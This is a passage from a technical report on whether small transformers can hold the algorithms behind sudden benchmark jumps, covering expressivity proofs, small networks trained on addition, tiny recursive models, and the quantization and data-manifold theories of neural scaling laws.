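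Changing the harness added 37 points to one model's score, more than the 33 points separating GPT-6 Astra from Claude Opus 5 in the published results. To measure how model size affects ARC-AGI-3 scores, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the same design and training data, then run them all in the same harness.

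## Whether small models could hold the algorithm

If the strong version of the new-algorithm hypothesis is right, smaller networks cannot represent the algorithm. Researchers can test this by proving what a network of a given size can compute, or by training a small network directly on the ability.

### What the proofs are about

A proof that a transformer can or can't compute a function has to specify the network's depth (the number of layers), width (the number of values it holds for each token), precision (the number of bits in each value), and number of attention heads per layer. A theorist can prove that a transformer of a given size can compute the function by describing weights that do it. Proving that it can't requires showing that every setting of the weights gives a wrong answer on at least one input.

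Most results describe how a network's size must grow with the length of its input, leaving out constant factors. A typical impossibility proof therefore shows that a network of any fixed size fails on some inputs once they are long enough, but not that a 12-layer network fails at a particular task. The inputs it fails on may be rare, so the network could still score well on a test.

### Copying what followed an earlier match

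The best-understood example is a copying task. The network has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last token is a, the previous a is in sixth place, and the answer is the b right after it. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head, and have observed such heads in many trained language models.

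Two attention layers are enough to hold the algorithm. In the first, every token attends to the one just before it and stores a copy of it, so the seventh position now holds "b, preceded by a". In the second, the final a attends to the latest position whose stored predecessor is a and copies the b there. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer can do this without feed-forward layers, the transformer's other main component. The first layer needs only positions, and the second mainly compares tokens, although it also needs some information about position to choose the latest of several matches.

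In a one-layer model, the final *a* can easily attend to the earlier *a*. But the model needs the token after the earlier *a*, and that token's representation contains no information about the token before it.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this difficulty into a proof, using a puzzle from communication theory. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has the position of one of them. Bob must name that bit after receiving a single message from Alice. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must contain at least k bits.

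The proof turns this puzzle into a copying task. The sequence alternates Bob's markers with Alice's bits and ends with a question mark. Bob's markers are all 0, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, so a network that solves the copying task outputs that bit. In a one-layer network, the final token receives a weighted average of contributions from all positions, and each contribution depends only on that position and the token there. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without seeing Bob's markers, and send him the totals.

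With h heads, width m and p bits of precision, those totals take up roughly h·m·p bits. The message must be at least k bits long, so h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to k, and therefore to the sequence length. A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length.

The gap is exponential, but it may matter only for very long inputs. A single layer with 6 heads, a width of 384 and 16-bit values has an h·m·p of 36,864. Even if the constant factor in the proof were as small as 1, the theorem would not rule out such a layer for sequences shorter than about 74,000 tokens. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which two-layer transformers learned the copying task and one-layer transformers were hard to train on it. Unless the sequences in those experiments were extremely long, the theorem alone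 does not explain the difficulty.

Similar arguments apply to other tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists checking matched brackets as another problem that a single layer cannot solve unless its size grows with the input. But a construction only shows that a certain number of layers is enough, and researchers sometimes find that fewer will do. When the network has to match the last several tokens instead of one, an earlier construction used three layers, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two suffice.

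### Chains of lookups

A harder version of the task repeats the lookup k times. In the sequence above, the first lookup leads from the final a to the b in seventh place. The second starts from that b, finds the previous b in fourth place, and returns the c that follows it. This seems to need k layers, one per lookup, as Wei and colleagues' argument about sequential steps would suggest.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that far fewer layers are enough. A transformer can follow a chain of k lookups with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, one head per layer and a fixed width. It needs so few because it does the lookups at every position at once. When each position has stored where one lookup leads, it can read what is stored at that destination to find where two lookups lead. The next layer extends this to four lookups, and the one after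 that to eight. By this formula, a chain of 1,000 lookups takes 11 layers. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12, which would be enough for 2,047 lookups.

Sanford and colleagues also give evidence that the depth has to grow with log k, but it rests on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that when many computers with limited memory exchange messages in rounds, the number of rounds they need to tell one large ring of points from two half-sized rings grows with the logarithm of the large ring's size. If it is true, a transformer of modest width cannot follow long chains of lookups with much less depth than the construction uses.

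They then trained transformers with two to six layers, and between 500,000 and five million parameters, on chains of up to 16 lookups. Four-layer networks learned chains of up to four lookups, five-layer networks up to eight, and six-layer networks up to 16. Wider networks followed the same trend, and the attention patterns closely resembled steps in the construction. On chains of 16 lookups, five layers fail and six succeed, because the sixth layer allows one more doubling. This jump is much like the one the strong version describes, but it comes from added depth, and all of these networks were tiny.

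### Keeping track of changes and finding paths

Two further problems come closer to what people mean by reasoning. One is tracking something through a series of changes, such as the positions of five cups as they are shuffled. This problem belongs to a family called regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. The other is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of links.

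Theorists believe that no transformer of fixed depth can solve either problem for inputs of every length. Such transformers can only solve problems in TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, and standard conjectures place both problems outside it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that depth growing with the logarithm of the input length is enough for both. For the cups, the network combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. For paths, it first finds which points are one link apart. Two points are then within two links of each other if some third point is within one link of both, and each repetition of this step doubles the distance.

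The table gives the number of layers each construction uses. The formulas are 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 for a string of n symbols and 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ for a network of n points.

| Size of the problem | Chain of k lookups | String of n symbols | Paths among n points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 21 | 26 |
| 128 | 9 | 33 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 45 | 38 |

Extra width is a poor substitute for depth here. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as any fixed power of n. They checked this by training transformers on 100 million sequences from a version of the cup problem, each with up to 1,024 shuffles. They then measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. They kept the best of several runs at each size, which is appropriate for testing what a network of that size can do.

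According to the fitted lines, a network with six layers and a width of 512 can handle about 23 shuffles. Doubling the width adds about seven, while increasing the depth to 24 layers raises the total to more than 300. A test that used only sequences of 100 shuffles would therefore show a jump in score as depth increased. The same increase in depth would raise the average score gradually on a test with many different lengths.

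These results count against the strong version if "larger" means more parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages also works with a fixed set of weights. For longer inputs, the network repeats one block of eight layers more times, which takes more computation but adds no parameters, and then applies nine final layers.

### Writing out the steps

When a model writes down intermediate results, each new token passes through all the layers again, with the earlier results as input. Sanford and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer working this way can simulate any computer program, if the number of written steps can grow as a power of the program's running time. The model's depth then no longer sets a fixed limit on what it can work out.

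A few written steps are not enough, though. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer remains within TC⁰ if the number of steps it writes grows only with log n, but can solve both of their problems if its number of layers grows at that rate. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must write at least k steps to follow a chain of k lookups, unless it is very large. A transformer with about log₂ k layers can follow the same chain without writing any steps.

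So a size limit may apply to models that must answer immediately but not to models that can write at length. Wei and colleagues reported a jump in which writing out reasoning on maths problems helped Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion parameters. Smaller versions could also write out steps, so they probably weren't held back by having too few layers for long calculations.

### How much the proofs say about real jumps

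The proofs don't establish whether training finds the weights they describe. It did in the experiments on lookups and cups, but there the researchers generated unlimited examples of the exact task, and ordinary text contains few such examples. The proofs also use idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that falls entirely on the best-matching positions, and Sanford and colleagues let the network apply any function to a single token's values without counting the parameters this would need.

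None of this work places a published benchmark jump at a proven threshold. Doing so would be difficult because developers usually increase depth, width and training computation together, so a jump between two models doesn't show that depth caused it. The theorems about growing inputs also don't apply to tasks such as three-digit addition, which has a fixed number of possible questions, so they don't rule out any of the GPT-3 models being able to do it.

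### Small networks taught to add

There is direct evidence that small models could hold the algorithm for addition. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained NanoGPT, a small open-source version of the GPT design, from random starting weights. The model had six layers and 10.6 million parameters, and it read each digit as a separate token. After 10,000 examples of addition with numbers of up to three digits, it got 87% of new sums right. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, or about 16,500 times as many, had scored 80% on three-digit sums when prompted.

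Lee and colleagues raised accuracy on addition to 99.97% by having the network write the answer backwards. The first digit of a sum can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 500 + 499 begins with a 9, but 500 + 500 begins with a 1. If the units come first, each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry. With reversed answers, accuracy rose from almost zero to almost perfect as the number of training examples increased from 1,000 to 4,000. The network's size stayed the same, so this sudden gain cannot have come from extra parameters.

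The network had learned more than a table of answers. When Lee and colleagues removed 500 numbers from the training data, the version trained on reversed answers still added them almost perfectly. But it had learned something narrower than the method taught in school. A network trained on one- and three-digit numbers couldn't add two-digit ones, and one trained on up to seven digits failed with eight. Lee and colleagues concluded that it had learned a mapping tied to the lengths it had seen, not a flexible algorithm. Such a mapping would still be enough to remove the jump in GPT-3's three-digit scores.

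They also fine-tuned (trained further) three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on 1,000 examples each. The smallest, Ada, had about 350 million parameters. The table shows accuracy on addition for different ways of writing the examples. The short worked steps give the digit sums and carries, and the detailed ones explain the whole procedure.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain sums | Reversed answers | Short worked steps | Detailed worked steps |
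|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | 0% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Curie | 0% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Davinci (largest) | 2% | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |

Only the largest model does at all well in the first four columns of scores, but with detailed steps the difference between the models disappears. Someone who saw only those four columns might wrongly conclude that addition requires a very large network. The detailed answers are about 258 tokens long, compared with five for a plain sum, so producing them is a different and easier computation than producing the answer at once.

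NanoGPT reached 87% on plain sums with a small fraction of Ada's parameters and ten times as many examples, so insufficient capacity doesn't explain Ada's 0.3% in the same style either. Size still mattered somewhat on subtraction, where the three models scored 81.5%, 92.5% and 99.5% with detailed steps.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Arithmetic is unusually easy to teach, because a program can generate any number of correct examples. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) applied fine-tuning to more general tests, including the MMLU exam questions and the GSM8K maths problems. They used OpenLLaMA models with three, seven and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points in training. With prompting alone, the three-billion-parameter models stayed at or close to chance, while the two larger sizes rose above it by the end of training.

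After fine-tuning on the task, models began to beat chance at a higher loss, which means that weaker models now succeeded. More fine-tuning data moved the starting point further. Snell and colleagues described each curve with a simple formula:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss on its original training text, B is the flat starting level, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is the slope after that. They found that E changed in a regular way with the logarithm of the number of fine-tuning examples. By extending that trend back to the few examples in a prompt, they could estimate when larger models would start to succeed without fine-tuning. On MMLU and GSM8K, this worked using models trained with about a quarter of the computation used by the first model to succeed. On two other tests, it worked only using models trained with about half as much computation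 as the first model to succeed.

The shift is evidence that a model with three billion parameters can achieve at least some of the improvement that had seemed to require seven billion. Part of the gain is trivial, because a model can learn from the examples which answers are most common. For instance, always giving the most common GSM8K answer scores 2.6%. Snell and colleagues treat this part of the gain as a rise in the starting level B, separate from the change in E.

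The flat stretch remained after fine-tuning, and copies saved early in training still failed. Those copies had exactly as many parameters as later ones that succeeded, so size cannot explain their failure. They lacked something that further training on general text supplied. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or brings out an ability it already has.

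For harder tasks, there may be no known example of a small model succeeding. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the programming problems in the APPS test. Snell and colleagues used the effect of fine-tuning to estimate that a model in the same series would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No such model exists, so nobody can check the estimate. It assumes that the larger model would be trained on the same text, which Meta had reportedly not optimised for programming, and it does not show how small a network could be and still solve the problems.

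Another way to teach a small model is distillation, in which it learns from the outputs of a larger one. As with fine-tuning, success would show that the small model can hold the ability, but failure would leave the question open. Lee and colleagues used a similar method with their detailed sums, except that a program produced the examples instead of a larger model. Snell and colleagues caution that a distilled model may not have the same abilities at a given loss as one trained in the usual way, so their forecasts may not apply to it.

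### Tiny recursive networks

The smallest networks to do well on a test of general reasoning apply the same layers repeatedly. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and seven million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. These scores were higher than those of many large language models at the time, including DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ARC Prize organisers gave the paper first prize in their 2025 competition (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

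Large models have since scored much higher. In the ARC Prize Foundation's own tests, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026. The tiny network still shows that a score of 45% does not require billions of parameters.

The network keeps a proposed answer and a set of working values. It updates the working values several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle for up to 16 rounds. In the version that solves Sudoku, the same two layers run 21 times per round, which amounts to 42 layers of computation, or 672 over 16 rounds. A network with few parameters can therefore be very deep in the sense relevant to the theorems about lookups and shuffles.

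Jolicoeur-Martineau tested different versions of the design on difficult Sudokus, using 1,000 puzzles for training and 423,000 for testing. The last row of the table is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier and larger recursive network.

| Network | Parameters | Layers of computation per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| Four layers, fewer repetitions | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |
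| Two layers, far fewer repetitions | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |
| Training signal limited to the last updates | 5 million | 42 | 56.5% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 24 | 55.0% |

Doubling the parameters made the results worse, perhaps because a larger network overfits when it has so few examples. Cutting the repetitions also made them worse. The largest drop within the tiny design came from a change that affects only training. The error signal that adjusts the weights passed back through only the last updates of a round instead of through a full cycle. The number of parameters and the depth were the same, so the network could represent everything that the best version could, but it did not learn as well.

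It is less clear which kind of repetition matters most. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an ARC Prize Foundation analysis of the earlier network, in which repeated rounds of correction raised its ARC score from 19% to 39%, while the recursion inside each round added only about three points. She attributes the larger benefit in her own design to training through the full cycle.

### Fitting alone and fitting beside everything else

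NanoGPT only did addition, and the Tiny Recursive Model solves only the kind of puzzle it was trained on. Their success shows that the algorithm, or a working substitute, fits in a small network devoted to one task. A general model has to fit it alongside grammar, facts and thousands of other skills.

Fine-tuning does not settle whether small models could hold the algorithm, because it can overwrite earlier learning. Lee and colleagues took a network that could add three-digit numbers and trained it further on only plain four-digit sums. Its accuracy on shorter sums collapsed immediately. A small model that learns a task through fine-tuning may similarly lose other abilities, so a proper test of capacity would have to check whether it kept them.

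In other experiments, NanoGPT learned to add almost perfectly while also training on the works of Shakespeare, given 40,000 examples of addition and a few worked sums in the prompt. The Shakespeare text was only about a million tokens, however, far less than a general language model is trained on. When NanoGPT learned five mathematical operations together rather than separately, its accuracy on subtraction fell from 80% to 73%, but addition rose from 84% to 88% and multiplication from 5% to 14%.

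Comparing sizes gives a rough idea of whether GPT-3 lacked the space for addition. Suppose that adding three-digit numbers took all 10.6 million of NanoGPT's parameters. That would be 8.5% of the smallest GPT-3 model, a large share for one minor skill, but less than 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model, which still got only 8% of three-digit sums right. Addition may take more parameters in GPT-3 than in NanoGPT because of how GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens, but it would have to take hundreds of times more before space became a serious obstacle at 13 billion parameters. More probably, ordinary text contains too few sums for the model to learn to use even that small share of its parameters for addition.

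## How many separate jumps could add up to smooth scaling laws

If a general model uses its parameters for common patterns first, only larger models will learn rarer skills such as addition. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases a theory of scaling laws on this idea. It proposes that networks gain knowledge and skills in separate steps as they grow, and that average loss falls smoothly because each step improves predictions on only a small part of the text.

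Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier conjectured that sudden changes may be ubiquitous as a network trains. If so, a smooth loss curve would be the sum of many small transitions. Michaud and colleagues name this conjecture as a strong influence. Their quantization model extends the idea to networks of different sizes and makes numerical predictions.

### What the theory assumes

Michaud and colleagues call the pieces "quanta", after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum is an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill. The theory makes three assumptions:

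1. Predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks acquire the most useful ones first. A larger network has the quanta of a smaller one, plus others from further down the list.
3. The frequency with which predictions need each quantum follows a power law.

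The theory doesn't imply that a larger network has new algorithms, because a quantum can be a fact. A network needs some way to do arithmetic to continue "2534 + 7261 =", but only a fact to continue "The capital of Mongolia is". A network that only stored facts would follow the same scaling law if predicting text required those facts with the right frequencies.

### From separate steps to a power law

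Number the quanta from the most to the least frequently needed, and let p_k be the probability that a randomly chosen token needs the k-th one. The power-law assumption is:

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each token needs exactly one quantum, and the loss on that token is b if the network lacks the quantum and a if it has it. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of:

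L(n) = a + (b − a) · (p₍ₙ₊₁₎ + p₍ₙ₊₂₎ + …)

The sum in the last bracket is the share of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks. For large n, it is close to the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, divided by ζ(α+1). That integral equals n^(−α)/α, so:

L(n) − a ≈ (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

The left-hand side is the reducible loss, the part that further learning could remove. It is proportional to n^(−α).

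Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and its reducible loss is proportional to N^(−α).

For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that need it. With D examples in total, about D·p_k of them need the k-th quantum, so the network can learn quanta up to the n-th, where D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) and the reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). The data exponent, α/(α+1), is smaller than α because later quanta are rarer, so doubling the number of quanta learned takes more than twice the data.

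If α is 0.4, doubling the parameters removes 1 − 2^(−0.4) of the reducible loss, or about 24%. Doubling the data removes about 18%. The table shows four networks, the smallest of which has room for 100 quanta.

| Relative number of parameters | Quanta in the network | Tokens whose quantum is missing | Tokens that need the last quantum gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12.7% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 9.7% | 1 in 5,200 |
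| 4 | 400 | 7.3% | 1 in 13,600 |
| 8 | 800 | 5.6% | 1 in 36,000 |

The network still learns each quantum all at once. When it learns the 200th, the loss drops from b to a on one token in 5,200 and stays the same on the rest, a change too small to notice on a plot of average loss. But on a test made up of only those tokens, the network would go from failing to succeeding.

Michaud and colleagues use this to explain why some benchmark scores jump and others rise steadily. A score jumps if the task depends on one quantum, or on several close together in the list, and rises gradually if the task's quanta are widely spread. This could also explain why GPT-3's predictions of sums improved so much faster with size than its predictions of text in general. The theory fits Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes get similar scores at the same loss, since equal loss would mean they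 had learned the same quanta. A theory without separate steps could also fit that finding.

The derivation does not require a and b to be the same for every quantum. For example, a network that lacks a quantum might fall back on guessing tokens by how common they are. The loss curve would then still be close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction.

### The test on parity tasks

To test whether real networks could behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with the required structure. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks applies. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask uses its own three of those 100 bits, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the three are on and 0 otherwise. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, which makes the most common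 subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

Michaud and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer, the row of units between input and output, and varied its width from 10 to 500 units. They also tracked progress over up to 200,000 training steps and, separately, varied the training set from 10,000 to five million examples. Average loss fell roughly as a power law in all three cases. On any one subtask, however, the network failed below a rough threshold of parameters or examples and succeeded above it. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

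The results were noisier when network width varied than when the amount of data varied, possibly because a network's starting weights influence which subtasks it learns. The data experiments all used one seed and one network size, so they could not reveal this variation.

The measured exponents differed from the predicted ones. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Learning time scaled as subtask frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. That alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks may account for some of the remaining gap, since the loss can reach zero once a network has learned all 500, while an endless list would leave a long tail of unlearned subtasks.

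For parameters, the exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's size may affect both how much it can hold and how well training works. For data, the exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. They measured each network when its average loss on new examples was lowest, before it had learned some of the subtasks. When they also counted the subtasks it learned later, the total grew with the amount of data about as predicted.

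The experiment shows that many separate steps can add up to a smooth power law in a trained network. It can't show that language has this structure, because the researchers built the separate subtasks and their frequencies into the data. Each step also may not be a new algorithm. Every subtask is the same operation on different positions, so the widest network may run the same algorithm as a narrower one, just more times.

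### A version that can be solved exactly

Michaud and colleagues assumed that quanta arrive suddenly and in order of frequency, without deriving this from how networks train. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived it for a simplified model of the same parity tasks. The model's output is a sum of terms a_k·b_k·g_k, one for each skill. The function g_k already gives the right answer on skill k, so training only has to adjust the numbers a_k and b_k until their product, R_k, reaches a target S. After training time T with learning rate η:

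R_k(T) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) · e^(−2η·p_k·S·T))

Learning of each skill follows an S-shaped curve because the growth rate of a_k depends on the size of b_k, and vice versa. Progress is slow while both are small, then speeds up, then levels off near the target. Frequency and time appear only as the product p_k·T, so a skill half as common takes twice as long to appear. The model has the same exponents for parameters and data as the original theory. When model size and training time are optimally balanced, the exponent for computation is α/(α+2).

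A real network has to learn g_k. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by adding one constant for each kind of scaling and fitting the constants to a two-layer network that learned a single skill. The adjusted model then predicted fairly well when each of five skills would appear in such a network as training time, data or width increased. By these estimates, the network needs about 800 examples to learn a skill and four hidden units to represent it. The times at which a transformer learned five such skills also followed the predicted power law.

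The match was loosest for width. Networks occasionally used their units for a rare skill while lacking a more common one, so the size at which a skill appeared varied from run to run. In the adjusted model, skills are also not quite all-or-nothing as width grows, because a network with two of the four units a skill needs has that skill at half strength. The model treats skills as independent, so it cannot represent a skill that works only in combination with another.

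### Limited capacity is different from a minimum size

At an estimated four units per skill, a network with four units could hold any one of the five skills. But the least common skill is complete only in a network with 20 units, because the more common skills take the first 16. Someone testing wider and wider networks would see this skill appear suddenly near 20 units and might wrongly conclude that smaller networks could not represent it, as the new-algorithm hypothesis would suggest.

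The same holds for the general derivation. Every quantum takes up C parameters, so a network with C parameters could hold the thousandth quantum if it trained on nothing else. A general network gains that quantum at about 1,000·C parameters because 999 others fill the space first. So the theory explains jumps without the strong version of the hypothesis, and it fits the success of small networks that only do addition. If the quantum is an algorithm, this amounts to the weak version, and training doesn't produce the algorithm in smaller general networks because other quanta take up the space.

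*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the theory to limits on what different architectures can represent. Its theoretical results give hybrid models an all-or-nothing advantage on some artificial tasks. To explain why this would help on ordinary text, where loss changes smoothly, the paper suggests that text contains a great many discrete tasks, and that each additional task an architecture can learn lowers its average loss slightly. If this is right, a scaling curve could likewise be smooth even if larger networks gain many abilities that smaller ones cannot represent.

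### Individual tokens in language models

Ordinary text has no labelled subtasks, so Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on single tokens. They recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about ten million tokens of new text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from the network's internal values, and all had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

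Average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smaller models. The estimate excludes the largest model, which did not fit the trend. If α is really that small, the list of quanta must be very long. By the formula above, a network with the million most useful quanta would, on about 30% of tokens, still lack the one it needed.

In the simplest form of the theory, the losses on individual tokens should form two clusters, one for tokens whose quantum the network has and another for the rest, but the measured losses did not. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and became more so in larger models, but they contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model had given the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. The lack of two clusters is not decisive evidence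 against the theory, because some text is inherently hard to predict, so even a network with every quantum would have a wide range of losses.

The loss on individual tokens across model sizes is more informative. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several sizes, which a theory with one quantum per token does not predict.

Michaud and colleagues reply that most tokens benefit from several quanta. They borrow two terms from genetics, where a single gene determines some traits and many genes contribute to others. A "monogenic" token depends on one quantum, so its loss drops once. A "polygenic" token depends on many quanta, which are learned at different model sizes and each reduce its loss a little. It is plausible that most tokens are polygenic, since predicting a word may draw on grammar, the subject of the text and the previous sentence.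 The power law still holds if the quanta's contributions are additive, because the average loss is still a sum over quanta, each weighted by how often predictions depend on it.

But the reply makes the theory hard to refute. The theory fits a curve with one drop or several, and even a smooth curve if the token depends on enough quanta. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They add that scaling might completely change what networks learn instead of adding to a fixed list.

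The single drops don't prove that anything discrete happened either. Each model is about 2.6 times the size of the previous one on average, so a gradual improvement between two sizes could look like a drop. Among ten million curves, some would have that shape through noise alone. Michaud and colleagues note that training several models of each size with different seeds would help distinguish real steps from noise, which would average out.

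### Searching for the quanta

The reply about polygenic tokens would be easier to test if researchers could identify quanta independently of the loss curves. Michaud and colleagues tried this using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on a given token. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be similar. The team computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with over 90% confidence, then used them to cluster the tokens into 400 groups.

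Many of the groups were coherent. In one, the model was continuing number sequences, and the correct token varied. But most groups involved predicting the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason, and some had no clear theme.

The sizes of the groups gave a rough check of the power law. If the exponent for loss is 0.083, the size of the k-th largest group should fall as k^(−1.08). The measured sizes fell as k^(−1.24). Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more and count the result as agreement, but the test is very loose. An exponent of 1.24 would imply a loss exponent, α, of 0.24, so doubling the parameters would remove about 15% of the reducible loss instead of 6%. On the parity tasks, where they knew the correct exponent was 1.4, the method gave about 1.1.

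The method also assumes that each token depends on one quantum, which Michaud and colleagues consider unlikely. They applied it only to two small models, the smallest Pythia model and TinyStories-33M, which was trained on simple stories. For each, they used tokens that the model already predicted well, so the results cannot show what larger models gain.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises two objections to this part of the theory. The first is that researchers can find quanta only after training, and the groups they find often do not match any skill a person would recognise. The second is that the theory treats skills as independent contributions, although many build on one another. The second objection matters more for large jumps. If a skill requires several others, it may appear late because they do, even if text often requires it. Michaud and colleagues had already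 suggested that the quanta might belong in a network of dependencies instead of a single list.

### The rival account, in which nothing jumps

A smooth power law can arise without separate steps. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) explain it by treating a network as an approximation to one continuous function. They assume the network represents its data as points on a d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, and that more parameters let it divide this surface into smaller cells.

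If the cells have width s, covering the surface takes about s^(−d) of them, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d) as the number of parameters, N, grows. Within each cell, the network approximates the function by a flat piece, just as short straight lines can approximate a curve. The error of a flat piece is proportional to s². Loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it scales as s⁴, or N^(−4/d). The exponent α is therefore 4/d.

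With d = 10, α is 0.4, as in the worked example above. Halving the width of the cells takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. Doubling the parameters removes 24% of the reducible loss, as in the quantization model, but the network never gains a new module. So we cannot distinguish the two theories by the shape of the average loss curve.

Sharma and Kaplan tested their formula by training small networks to imitate other networks whose outputs depended on between two and 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' internal representations, and found that 4/α was close to d. The formula also agreed well with results on a standard set of small images.

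The theory fit language much less well. The known exponent for language models was about 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. This does not contradict their theory, which allows loss to fall faster than 4/d predicts when the function has a simple structure, but it means the theory did not predict the exponent for language. The measurement is also uncertain, because the method is less reliable above about 20 dimensions. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) also describes a simple example in which loss does not scale as the approximation account predicts.

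The quantization model predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, while Sharma and Kaplan expect the two to be similar. For language models, the quantization model predicts 0.077 for data and 0.083 for parameters, a gap so small that other kinds of data offer a better test. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several studies and found that in most of the results from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the data exponent was smaller, as the quantization model predicts. But Sharma and Kaplan, citing the same study, had reported that the data exponents were slightly larger in almost all cases. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the existing results are too messy to support or contradict their model.

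The basic quantization model treats parameters and data as separate limits, so only the scarcer one matters. In practice they interact, and a larger network learns more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes a formula in which both resources determine the number of skills a network learns. The formula behaves correctly when either resource is abundant, but in between it is a smooth interpolation that is not derived from how training works.

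More recently, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted a scaling exponent for language without listing any skills. It uses two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. These determine how fast loss should fall with more data, with no constants left to fit, and the paper reports a close match for GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two collections of text. The quantization model has no equivalent success, since researchers work out its α from the loss curve it is meant to explain. However, the new result covers only scaling with data, and a correct prediction of average loss doesn't show whether individual abilities arrive suddenly.

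The two older theories may also be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines them in a model with discrete subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law, and a continuous surface that the network approximates more and more finely. In such a model, a larger network could both gain new abilities and become more accurate at those it already had. The model's predictions still needed testing on more realistic examples.

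## Small networks whose learned algorithm has been worked out

Loss curves alone can't show whether a network gains separate abilities or only approximates one function more closely. In small networks trained on a single task, researchers can sometimes work out the whole learned procedure from the weights and then trace when it formed. The best-known cases involve grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later.

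### Grokking

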